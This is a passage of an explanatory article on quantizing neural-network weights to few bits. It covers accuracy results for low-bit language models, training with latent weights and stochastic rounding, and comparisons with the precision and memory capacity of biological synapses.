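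The bit-width also leaves out the scale, which the file has to store. For 4-bit weights, a 16-bit scale shared by eight weights adds 2 bits to each, for a total of 6. Groups of 128 are more common and bring the total down to 4.125. Whole models often exceed their stated bit-width by more than this. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) found that a popular series of "2-bit" versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, takes 2.82 to 3.62 bits per weight because it keeps the most sensitive parts at higher precision.

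### Very large values and three ways to reduce the error

A few very large values increase the rounding error for the other weights in their group, because they set the scale for the whole group. If the weight of 0.42 were 4.2 instead, the scale would be 0.6. Five of the other seven weights would round to zero and the remaining two to 0.6 and −0.6, so for those seven a 4-bit format would be no better than a three-valued one. The typical error would rise from 0.014 to 0.18.

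Smaller groups limit the damage to fewer weights but need more scales. Another option is to cut off the largest values, which makes the steps finer for the rest. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that this helps below 4 bits but reduces accuracy at 4 bits.

Rotation spreads a large value over the whole group. It replaces each weight with a mixture of all the weights in the group, and the network mixes the inputs in the same way, so the output would be unchanged without rounding. In the example, a standard 8×8 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√8 or −1/√8, reduces the largest value from 4.2 to 1.7. The step shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24 and the typical error from 0.18 to 0.046.

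Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) reduces the rounding error in the weights that matter most because their inputs are large. It multiplies those weights by some factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. In the original group, the weight 0.08 rounds to 0.06. Doubling it first gives 0.16, which rounds to 0.18. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.09, so the error falls from 0.02 to 0.01. This works as long as the enlarged weight does not become the largest in its group.

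GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. Suppose the inputs to the weights −0.26 and −0.38 are always equal, so that only the sum of the weights, −0.64, matters. Rounding each weight separately gives −0.24 and −0.36, a sum of −0.60. GPTQ also rounds the first to −0.24, but then moves the second from −0.38 to −0.40 to compensate, and this rounds to −0.42. The sum is −0.66, which halves the error, although the second weight is now further from its original value. GPTQ uses sample text to measure how strongly inputs vary together. If the inputs are unrelated, it cannot compensate in this way.

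### Accuracy from 16 bits down to 1

Sukthanker and Cameron compared many versions of Qwen3-1.7B on the same tests. The table shows the average score on seven short tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction, and the score on MATH-500, 500 mathematics problems that the model answers after writing out its reasoning.

| Version | Bits per weight, whole model | Seven short tests | MATH-500 |
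|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 58.9 | 91.2 |
| "4-bit" (Q4_K_M) | 5.15 | 58.7 | 90.8 |
| "3-bit" (Q3_K_M) | 4.37 | 55.7 | 84.3 |
| "2-bit" (Q2_K) | 3.62 | 49.2 | 41.9 |
| "2-bit" (IQ2_XXS) | 2.82 | 38.2 | 1.0 |
| ThinkBit | 2.42 | 53.8 | 73.0 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 2.15 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.15 | 49.7 | 28.7 |

The four versions between the original and ThinkBit were made by rounding the weights after training. ThinkBit adds quantization-aware training, in which the network adapts to its rounded weights. It scored much better in mathematics at 2.42 bits per weight than a version without this training did at 3.62 bits, so the method can matter more than the number of bits.

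Larger models lose less accuracy. ThinkBit scored 94.8 on MATH-500 with the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3, against 97.5 for the original. On the harder problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, the score still fell substantially, from 73.6 to 57.7.

The loss can be hard to notice on easy tests. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a model card from a company that makes low-bit models, compares versions of the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 on 15 benchmarks. The original averaged 85.07, a "4-bit" version that actually uses 5.2 bits per weight averaged 84.99, and a "2-bit" version that uses 2.8 averaged 72.73. The "2-bit" version scored 89 on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where the original scored 93, but only 57.5 on the AIME math exam, where the original also scored 93.

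Part of the problem is that coarse models do not always finish their reasoning. The original Qwen3-1.7B finished on 99.2% of attempts at MATH-500. Before Sukthanker and Cameron added long worked solutions to the training data, their 2-bit versions finished on only 55% to 88% of attempts and never reached an answer on the rest. Small errors have more chances to send a model off course in a long calculation than in a test that scores a single word.

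### A test in which 8 bits did worse than 4

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
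|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3 | 65.1 | 92.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9 | 61.4 | 84.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8 | 11.2 | 81.3 |

At 8 bits, nine of the 14 models changed by less than one percentage point. The other five, all based on Meta's Llama, lost at least 23 points. They included every model in the test with 70 billion weights.

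Coarse weights cannot explain the collapse, because 8-bit steps are 18 times finer than 4-bit ones. Saukkoriipi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the quantization scheme. They used the bitsandbytes software library, whose standard 8-bit method rounds both the weights and the activations, which are the signals that pass between layers. Its 4-bit method leaves the activations at 16 bits. Very large activations are therefore a plausible cause, as is a fault in how the software handled these models, but the study tested neither explanation.

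Some models lost more at 4 bits than the results for the two best-known models suggest. Several small models lost 4 to 7 points, and Llama-3.3-70B lost 10. Rounding to 4 bits is usually safe, but it has to be tested for each model and task.

### What changes between 3 bits and 2

Liu and colleagues further trained finished full-precision models with weights of 4, 3, 2, 1.58 (three possible values) and 1 bit. At 3 and 4 bits, the models came close to their original accuracy after about 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 2 bits and below, they needed about 30 billion tokens and levelled off below their original accuracy.

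The total change in the weights was also larger at 2 bits and below, at about 40% of the original weights, compared with 10% to 20% at 3 and 4 bits. Liu and colleagues conclude that training at 3 or 4 bits compensates for rounding with small adjustments to the existing solution, while training at 2 bits or fewer requires new internal representations.

The change in the weights is weak evidence for this if the comparison used rounded weights, because rounding alone would cause much of the jump. For weights that follow a bell curve, Sukthanker and Cameron's estimates imply a typical rounding error of about 20% at 3 bits, 38% at 2 bits and 43% with three values, even with the best scale for each group. The accuracy of Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, is better evidence.

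| Method | Bits | Average on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 74.6 |
| Plain rounding | 2 | 35.7 |
| GPTQ | 2 | 35.9 |
| AWQ | 2 | 36.1 |
| ParetoQ | 2 | 71.2 |
| ParetoQ | 1.58 | 69.0 |
| ParetoQ | 1 | 64.1 |

Guessing would score about 35 on these tests, so the three post-training methods left the model with almost none of its ability. Yet a 2-bit network of the same size can keep most of the original's ability. As with the two-valued perceptrons in the previous section, good coarse weights exist, but rounding good precise weights does not produce them.

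The choice of values also matters more when there are fewer of them. A 2-bit code can represent −2, −1, 0 and 1, which include zero but only one positive value, or −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are balanced around zero but don't include it. Liu and colleagues got better results with the balanced set at 2 bits, and slightly better results with sets that include zero at 3 and 4 bits.

A low-bit network can sometimes be improved without retraining its coarse weights. Sukthanker and Cameron froze every code in their low-bit Qwen3-1.7B and trained only the scales and some normalization parameters, together less than 1% of the model. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 14.8 to 47.5. Given the same input, each block of layers reproduced the original block's output less accurately than before, but the whole network's predictions came much closer to the original's because the new scales made errors in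 different layers offset one another.

The error in individual weights is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network works. The same might be true of synapses if neurons can tune their overall sensitivity precisely.

### Models with three weight values

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, trained a model whose 2 billion weights were limited to three values from the start. Training used 4 trillion tokens and finer latent weights, which are not needed once training is finished. The model averaged 54.2 on 16 benchmarks, compared with 55.2 for the 16-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B. Excluding the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers, it takes up 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

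This comparison does not isolate the effect of precision, because BitNet has a third more weights and was trained on less than a quarter as much text. BitNet scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5 on school mathematics (58.4 against 56.8) but lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53.2 against 60.3). Qwen2.5 still scored 58.1 on MMLU after GPTQ had rounded its weights to 4 bits.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *pQuant*, training models of the same size on the same 100 billion tokens. The results for models with 1.3 billion weights include perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 14.4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14.4 equally likely tokens.

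| Weights | Bits per weight | Average on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Three values | 1.58 | 44.4 | 16.9 |
| pQuant | 1.35 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Two values | 1 | 42.6 | 21.8 |

Restricting this model's weights to three values lowered its accuracy by one point and noticeably reduced its certainty. This does not contradict the 2024 paper by Ma and colleagues, which reported parity with 16-bit models only from about 3 billion weights upwards. Liu and colleagues are sceptical of such parity claims because the 16-bit models in the comparison fell short of current standards.

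pQuant is an attempt to improve on two-valued weights. In an ordinary model, a few weights affect the output far more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that this difference almost disappears in a two-valued model, and they suspect that this limits what the model can express. They therefore added a small parallel branch with 8-bit weights and let training determine what it would carry. The branch contains 5% of the weights but accounts for 30% of the bits. A simpler design that kept 8% of the weights at high precision, without a separate branch, did much worse. Where the precision goes can thus matter more than the average number of bits.

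The largest gains from three-valued weights in 2026 come from models derived from existing ones. PrismML converted Qwen3.6-27B to three values throughout the language model, using 1.71 bits per weight including scales. The resulting model, Ternary Bonsai 27B, averaged 80.5 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for the original and 76.1 for a two-valued version. Mathematics scores fell least, from 95.3 to 93.4, while instruction-following scores fell from 78.5 to 71.8. PrismML reports that the 27-billion-weight model in the successor family, Bonsai 2, keeps 98.2% of the original's average score.

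The developer reported these figures, and Sukthanker and Cameron note that it has not published its training data or method for the first Bonsai models. In Sukthanker and Cameron's own tests of smaller versions, limiting weights to three values lowered scores considerably more. Ternary Bonsai 8B scored 83.7 on MATH-500, compared with 96.9 for the original, and the 1.7-billion-weight version scored about half as much as its original. The models' smaller size probably explains part of the difference.

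### The format of a leading open model

Low-bit weights are now used in large models as well as on small devices. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026) reports that it scored close to the leading Western models of the time. NVIDIA's model card lists 4-bit weights in the MXFP4 format and 8-bit activations. Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers.

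MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format whose positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. At this size, 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits.

Other companies have repackaged the model for their own hardware. NVIDIA (2026) released a version in its NVFP4 format, which stores 4-bit weights in groups of 16 that share an 8-bit scale, for about 4.5 bits per weight. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* uses 4 bits for the expert subnetworks, only a few of which process each token, and 8 bits for attention, which relates tokens to one another.

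### What stays precise in a low-bit model

The number of bits per weight describes the precision of only one part of a network's computation. Even networks whose weights can take only three values do much of their computation at higher precision.

| Part of the network | Usual precision |
|---|---|
| Activations | 8 bits in BitNet and Kimi K3, 16 bits in many models with 4-bit weights |
| Running sums inside a neuron | 32 bits in one implementation of three-valued models |
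| Scales | 16 bits for every 128 weights in ThinkBit and Bonsai |
| Normalization parameters | Higher than the weights, even in Bonsai |
| Tables that convert tokens to and from numbers | Often 16 bits, but 2 bits in ThinkBit and three values in Bonsai |

The sums need many bits because they combine many products. A neuron with 4,096 inputs, 8-bit activations and three-valued weights can have a sum as large as 4,096 × 127 = 520,192, positive or negative, which takes 20 bits to represent exactly. Georganas and colleagues describe an implementation for ordinary computer processors that adds such products in 32-bit registers and applies the scale once per group.

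The conversion tables affect file size most in small models. When Sukthanker and Cameron kept the table of Qwen3-1.7B at 16 bits, it took up 64% of a 0.98-gigabyte file. Reducing both the table and the output layer to 2 bits shrank the file to 0.52 gigabytes.

A comparison with the brain has to include these parts too. An activation corresponds to a spike or a series of spikes, and the running sum corresponds to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which varies continuously but is noisy. Experiments with 4-bit weights show that a network can tolerate coarse weights when its signals and sums are precise, but not that it would still work if those were as unreliable as they are in the brain.

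### Chips with noisy weights

Rounding is an imperfect model of a synapse, because a continuous range of sizes with noise fits the electron microscope data at least as well as fixed steps do. Analog chips are a closer physical parallel. They store each weight as how easily current flows through a tiny device (its conductance). In phase-change memory, for example, the conductance depends on how much of a small piece of material is crystalline.

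The chip represents an input as a voltage, and the current through each device equals that voltage times the device's conductance. The currents from many devices add together in one wire, so the circuit does both the multiplication and the addition. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers often represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

These weights and synapses are imprecise in similar ways. Programming a device leaves its conductance slightly off target, just as two synapses with the same history end up with slightly different sizes. Each reading adds new noise, as the random release of vesicles does at a synapse, and conductance drifts over time, as the volume of a spine does.

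This noise can be compared with rounding error. Rounding errors spread evenly over a step have a standard deviation of the step divided by √12. With 4 bits, the step is one seventh of the largest weight, so the error is about 4% of that weight. An analog device that misses its target by 4% of the largest weight, on average, is thus about as accurate as a 4-bit one. However, the bell-curve method of Bartol and colleagues gives the same device about 24 distinguishable levels, or 4.6 bits. A bit count obtained from the scatter of synapse sizes can therefore be slightly higher than the bit-width with the same error.

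Comparing relative errors gives a similar result. The coefficient of variation of the same-axon pairs in the CA1 region was 0.083, and the corrected estimate given earlier was about 0.17. If spine volume is used as a measure of strength, the typical error is 8% to 17%. In the block of eight weights, the error was 5% at 4 bits and 14% at 3 bits. CA1 synapses are therefore roughly as precise as 3- to 4-bit weights, and artificial networks still tolerate rounding well at around that precision.

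Networks need different training for the two types of error. A rounding error is the same every time, so a network can adapt to it exactly. An analog chip's errors are unpredictable and differ from one chip to the next. To prepare a network for them, engineers add a new random error to each weight at every training step, calculate how the weights should change, and apply the change to the weights without the added error.

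This favours solutions in which small changes to the weights do little harm. For small noise with standard deviation σ, the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) increases by about

½ × σ² × the sum of the curvatures

where the curvature for a weight measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as that weight moves. With σ = 0.05, a curvature of 200 adds 0.25 to the loss, while a curvature of 2 adds only 0.0025. Training with noise therefore steers the network away from sharp minima and towards flat ones, much like the dense clusters of good settings in the perceptron. Too much noise during training can reduce accuracy, so engineers try to match the level they expect on the chip.

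Some analog errors can also be corrected after training. Repeating a calculation four times and averaging the results halves the reading noise, but it takes more time and energy and does not reduce programming errors. Multiplying the outputs by 1/0.9 restores them if every device has lost 10% of its conductance, but leaves an error in each device if some have lost 5% and others 15%.

A synapse is far noisier than such a chip when it transmits a signal. At a release probability of 0.1, the response to one spike has a standard deviation three times its mean, whereas the noise in the analog example is a few per cent of the largest weight. A neuron can still get a fairly reliable total by adding up many inputs. If 1,000 spikes arrive at equally strong synapses that release independently, the standard deviation of the total is 3/√1,000, or about 9%, of its mean.

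## Why learning needs finer resolution than the finished weights

Many of the low-bit networks in the previous section relied on a higher-precision copy of their weights during training. Training changes a weight in steps far smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, and rounding to the nearest value erases any step smaller than half that gap. A related problem applies to synapses, which seem to have few distinguishable strengths but, unlike the weights of a finished network, keep changing as the brain learns.

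### Changes that rounding erases

Even 16 bits can be too few for learning. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with a learning rate of one millionth, so a typical weight moved by about 0.000001 per step. The models calculated with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer bits for a number's digits than the format in the first section's example.

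In the smallest model, the median weight magnitude was 0.025. Near that value, bfloat16 numbers are 0.000122 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them has to move 0.000061 before it rounds to the next. That takes about 61 steps in the same direction. With the 4-bit gap of 0.06 from the previous section, it would take 30,000 steps.

After the first four steps, 1.16% of the bfloat16 weights had changed. In FP16, whose gaps between representable values are an eighth as wide, 9.21% had changed, and the model needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same score.

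How much harm rounding does depends on whether the weight changes it erases are added up elsewhere. Nazemi and colleagues added them up in a 32-bit copy of the weights, so rounding only delayed the changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that training in pure bfloat16, without such a copy, loses them permanently.

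Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured the effect of that loss on two models that control robots, SmolVLA and π0.5. In bfloat16, any change smaller than 1/512 of a weight vanishes. A change of 0.00001 has no effect on a weight larger than about 0.004, and 88% of the weights Singh trained in SmolVLA are larger than that. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks after training with most weights stored only in bfloat16 and with a 32-bit copy of all weights.

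| Model and learning rate | Mostly bfloat16 only | With 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, default rate | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, a tenth of the default | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, default rate | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, a tenth of the default | 5.1% | 80.9% |

Singh tested all the models at the same precision, however they were trained, so the gaps reflect the precision of learning. The largest gaps overstate the usual effect, because at the lower learning rates the training was too short even for models with a 32-bit copy. SmolVLA's gap at the default rate also shrank to 4.2 points when the robot re-planned every 10 actions instead of every 50.

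### Keeping the remainder, or rounding at random

One remedy is the latent weight. In the first section's 4-bit example, it accumulated seven corrections of 0.01 before the coarse weight moved from 0.36 to the next value, 0.48.

Stochastic rounding is the other. It rounds a number up or down at random, with a probability that depends on where the number lies between the two nearest allowed values:

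probability of rounding up = (number − lower value) / (upper value − lower value)

Adding a correction of 0.01 to a weight of 0.36 moves it a twelfth of the way to 0.48. The weight then jumps to 0.48 with probability 1/12 and otherwise returns to 0.36, so its average change is 0.01. If 1,200 weights receive this correction, about 100 of them jump.

Stochastic rounding keeps the average correct but makes individual weights noisy. After 12 corrections of 0.01, a weight has moved by 0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.115. The method therefore works best when many weights contribute to the same result or when training lasts long enough for the noise to average out.

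The two remedies also work together. Nazemi and colleagues kept the 32-bit copy and rounded it stochastically to bfloat16 after each step, and bfloat16 models then learned as fast as FP16 models. Doubling the learning rate also closed the gap, but it moved the model about 1.5 times as far from its starting point for the same score.

### What low-bit training stores at high precision

In *BitNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained language models whose weights could take only two values. The program stored a high-precision latent weight for each one and rounded it afresh for every calculation. It also kept the gradients, which give the direction and size of each change, at high precision.

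Rounding also complicates this kind of training because a tiny change in a latent weight usually leaves the coarse weight, and therefore the network's error, unchanged. The calculated gradient is then zero. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, calculates the gradient for the coarse weight and applies the resulting change to the latent weight, as if no rounding had taken place.

All this takes far more memory than the finished weights do. Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, counts 97 bits per weight when training a two-valued network: 1 for the weight, 32 for the latent weight and 64 for two running averages that Adam, the standard training algorithm, uses to set the size of each step. A model with 100 million such weights takes up 12.5 megabytes when finished and about 1.2 gigabytes in training. Some of those bits aren't strictly needed, since *When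 are 1.58 bits enough?* (2024) describes training three-valued models with 16-bit latent weights.

Training in 4-bit floating point works similarly. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens. Most of its multiplications used 4-bit numbers, and those in 16% of the main layers used 16-bit numbers, but the stored weights, their gradients and the running averages had 32 bits. NVIDIA rounded gradients stochastically and weights to the nearest value.

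The loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Scores on a hard knowledge test were almost identical (62.58 against 62.62), but the average on coding tests was lower (56.7 against 59.5).

By 2026, 4-bit training could bring a model's loss within about 1% of the loss from 16-bit training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit recipes on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights. After 1 trillion tokens, the best recipe's training loss was less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% above for the larger. That recipe kept the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits. With 4 bits in every layer, training of the smaller model broke down after 300 billion tokens. Short experiments can miss such failures, and the ranking of the recipes did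 not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

The fine digits of a latent weight can matter until the last rounding. In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned Falcon-E-1B, a model with three-valued weights, on school mathematics at a very low learning rate, after which it got 58.8% of problems right. The developer's export program rounds the latent weights to bfloat16 before converting them to three values, and the exported model scored 0.8%.

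During fine-tuning, about 4.1 million weights changed from zero to a nonzero value. Most of their latent weights had only just crossed the threshold, and rounding to bfloat16 pushed 96.3% of them back across it. When Sahai and colleagues saved the three-valued weights directly, the model kept its accuracy. Three values per weight were therefore enough to run the fine-tuned model, but 16-bit latent weights were too coarse to determine which value each weight should take.

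The collapse was mostly due to answer format. When the last number in each response counted as the answer, accuracy fell only to 47.1%. The developer recommends a learning rate 160 times higher, and at that rate exporting made no detectable difference.

### Attempts to do without latent weights

In *ECO*, Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 8-bit weights, without keeping a higher-precision copy of them. The table shows the final loss for a model with 800 million weights.

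| Stored weights | Weights in the calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 16 bits | 2.531 |
| 32 bits | 8 bits | 2.534 |
| 8 bits, rounded to nearest | 8 bits | training failed |
| 8 bits, rounded stochastically | 8 bits | 2.947 |
| 8 bits, rounded stochastically, with ECO | 8 bits | 2.540 |

Using 8-bit weights in the calculation raised the loss by less than 0.004, while storing them at 8 bits with stochastic rounding raised it by another 0.41. ECO recovers nearly all of this by adding a multiple of each rounding error to the momentum, a running average of recent gradients that Adam keeps anyway, so the next steps make up for what rounding removed. This saves 3 of the 12 bytes that training otherwise needs per weight, but training still needs fine resolution because the momentum has to hold the lost digits at high precision.

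Zhao, Tabaru and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding*, trained three-valued weights without a latent copy. With stochastic rounding, a weight of −1 that receives a change of 0.02 has a 2% chance of becoming 0. The models learned, though less well than BitNet models with latent weights. They failed to learn when weights were rounded to the nearest value instead.

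Zhao and colleagues also trained a model with 1 billion 8-bit weights and no latent copy. Its perplexity was 25.4, compared with 28.2 for their BitNet model and 20.0 for a full-precision one. Rounding the finished weights to three values raised its perplexity to 27.3. In this setting, the extra bits mattered more for learning than for running the trained model.

Bonin replaced the latent weight with a buffer of 2 to 8 bits. Changes too small to flip a two-valued weight go into its buffer. When the buffer reaches a threshold, the weight flips and the program subtracts the size of the flip from the buffer. Because the buffer is also coarse, the program has to round it stochastically. Training stops altogether if the program rounds to the nearest value instead.

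With 8-bit buffers and a limit on the size of each change, the loss was between 2.3% lower and 2.9% higher than with ordinary latent weights across six model sizes. With 4-bit buffers, it was 3% to 18% higher than with 8-bit ones. The models were tiny, with at most 19 million weights outside the tables that convert tokens to numbers, and their full-precision parts still used Adam. Bonin also found that an ordinary latent weight works equally well when cut to the same total number of bits. The experiment suggests that a two-valued weight needs about 8 bits of hidden state to learn well, rather than the usual 96.

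### How new memories overwrite old ones

An engineer can discard the latent weights when training ends, but an animal has to keep learning with the synapses it has. Daniel Amit and Stefano Fusi showed in *Learning in neural networks with material synapses* (1994) that this is a serious problem when synapses have only a few possible strengths between fixed limits. Each new memory changes some of the synapses that stored earlier ones, so old memories fade quickly.

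A simplified version shows why. Suppose that N synapses each have a strength of −1 or +1. Every memory assigns a random target strength to each synapse, and the synapse switches to its target with probability q. After t more memories, the synapses still match their original targets slightly more often than chance. Added up over all N synapses, this match gives the memory's signal, and the noise comes from the random strengths that the other memories have left:

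signal / noise = √N × q × (1 − q)^t

If a memory is lost when its signal equals the noise, memories last as follows.

| Switching probability | Initial signal/noise, 10,000 synapses | Memories until lost, 10,000 synapses | Memories until lost, 1 million synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 | 44 |
| Best value for each N | 2.7 | 36 | 367 |

With a fixed switching probability, memory lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. In the second row, a hundred times as many synapses doubles the lifetime. If the probability falls as the number of synapses rises, lifetime grows with the square root of that number, but learning is slower, so each memory starts out barely stronger than the noise.

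Synapses that could add up changes without limit would do far better. Barrett and van Rossum, in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, show that when N such synapses store m memories, each memory's signal is √(N/m) times the noise. By the same criterion, 10,000 of them could hold about 10,000 memories instead of 36. Real synapses have a limited size, so their strength alone cannot reach this benchmark.

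A synapse that switches with a small probability works like stochastic rounding, making an occasional large change instead of a small one each time. Barrett and van Rossum find that this is the best strategy for a neuron with many synapses, because a few synapses are enough to record each memory and the rest can preserve older ones.

### What extra strengths buy

More levels of strength help synapses retain memories for longer, but the gain is limited. If each synapse has 26 evenly spaced levels, and each new memory moves it one level up or down with the probability that best preserves memories, 10,000 synapses retain a memory until about 540 more have been stored. This is 15 times as many as with two levels, but still far fewer than 10,000.

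Barrett and van Rossum measured how much information a neuron's synapses hold about whether it has seen a pattern before. When a neuron has many synapses, the information per synapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels each synapse has, up to a ceiling. The information per synapse is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of synapses, so the neuron's total grows only with that square root. When a neuron has few synapses, extra levels add almost nothing.

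The boundary between few and many synapses depends on what fraction of inputs are active at once. If 0.5% are active, the boundary is about 10,000 two-level synapses, roughly the number on a hippocampal neuron. Sparse activity can therefore also protect memories. When patterns are extremely sparse, the number of memories a network can store in two-level synapses grows almost as the square of the number of neurons.

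For sparse patterns and few synapses, the best learning rule leaves 67% of the synapses at the lower strength. In the recordings by O'Connor and colleagues, 12 of 17 synapses (71%) seemed to start at the lower strength. The match is encouraging, but many other rules would also leave most synapses weak, and 17 is a small sample.

### Hidden variables with several timescales

Hidden state could also make memories last longer. In the cascade model, which Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott introduced in *Cascade models of synaptically stored memories* (2005), a synapse has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of hidden levels. A signal to change always flips the synapse at the first level, but does so half the time at the second, a quarter of the time at the third and one time in 16 at the fifth. A flip takes the synapse to the first level of the other strength. Signals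 that reinforce its current strength push it to deeper levels.

Synapses at the first levels record new memories strongly, and those at deeper levels preserve old ones. A memory's signal therefore starts high and then fades roughly as a power of its age, which is much slower than exponential decay. This requires little extra state. A synapse with two strengths and ten levels for each has 20 possible states, or 4.3 bits, although its strength alone carries only one bit.

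Hidden levels may not be the best use of those bits. Barrett and van Rossum compared a six-state cascade synapse with a synapse that had six different strengths. When the neuron had many synapses, the cascade synapse stored more information than a two-state synapse but less than the synapse with six strengths. However, they measured total information, and a synapse that stores more in total may still lose its oldest memories sooner.

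In *Computational principles of synaptic memory consolidation* (2016), Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi model a synapse with several hidden variables instead of one series of levels. They compare these variables to a row of beakers of liquid connected by tubes, where the level in the first beaker is the synaptic strength. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before, and each tube lets through half as much, so each variable responds about four times more slowly than the one before it. A new memory raises or lowers the first level, and the change gradually spreads down the row. The slow beakers later push the first one back towards its older level.

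In this model, a memory's signal fades in inverse proportion to the square root of its age. Its lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, so 10,000 synapses could keep a memory while roughly 10,000 more are stored, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Since each variable is four times slower than the last, about seven of them cover a 10,000-fold range of timescales. The variables can also be coarse, with a limited number of levels and random jumps between them. Seven variables with eight levels each would amount to 21 bits, three of which would be visible in the synapse's strength.

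In *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses*, Feng and Brunel studied a simpler kind of hidden state. A synapse's strength behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Each memory pushes it one unit in either direction, and between memories it rolls back towards the nearest valley floor. In the best-performing networks, a synapse at the valley floor often needed several pushes in the same direction to cross the ridge and switch. Its position within a valley depended on recent pushes, much as Bonin's buffer holds changes that have not yet flipped a weight.

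Feng and Brunel then made the network's activity depend only on which valley each synapse was in. The network still stored far more patterns than one with ordinary two-state synapses that switched equally often. A synapse's position within its valley no longer affected the network's activity, so the advantage came from how that position affected later switching.

With one valley and a fixed rate of return to its floor, the number of retrievable patterns grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. With two valleys, it can grow slightly faster than the square root of the network's size, at least for patterns in which half the neurons are active. Deeper valleys reduce the number of patterns the network can store but protect them better against noise, which may be worthwhile for synapses that drift as much as those in the imaging studies.

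### Latent weights as hidden synaptic state

Axel Laborieux, Maxence Ernoult and colleagues (2021) connected this theory with machine learning in *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks*. Neuroscientists use "metaplasticity" to mean changes in how easily a synapse can change. In a network with weights of −1 and +1, latent weights of 0.1 and 2 both give a weight of +1, but the second takes much longer to flip. Laborieux and colleagues therefore interpret the size of the latent weight as a hidden state of the synapse.

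They strengthened the effect by changing the training rule. Whenever an update would move a latent weight h towards zero, they multiplied it by

1 − tanh²(m × |h|)

where m sets the strength of the protection. With m = 1, a latent weight of 0.1 receives 99% of such an update and a latent weight of 2 only 7%. Networks trained this way on a sequence of image-recognition tasks forgot much less of the earlier ones, although the program didn't tell them when one task ended and the next began.

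This shows that the same variable can both accumulate changes too small to affect the coarse weight and protect old learning from new. The comparison with biology is only a loose one, because a latent weight is a single finely graded number updated with precise gradients, while a synapse would probably have to combine several coarse, noisy variables and learn from less precise signals.

### Evidence for hidden state in real synapses

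The most direct evidence comes from the CA3 recordings described earlier, in which connections of similar strength responded differently to the same pulses. Other hippocampal experiments support this. Huang, Colino and colleagues (1992), in *The influence of prior synaptic activity on the induction of long-term potentiation*, found that weak stimulation can temporarily make the synapses it activates harder to strengthen, without affecting others. Uwe Frey and Richard Morris (1997), in *Synaptic tagging and long-term potentiation*, found that a change that would normally fade within hours can last if other synapses on the same neuron receive strong stimulation at about the same time. They concluded that activity leaves a temporary tag that lets a synapse capture newly made proteins. Two equally strong synapses can therefore change differently later, depending on whether they carry a tag.

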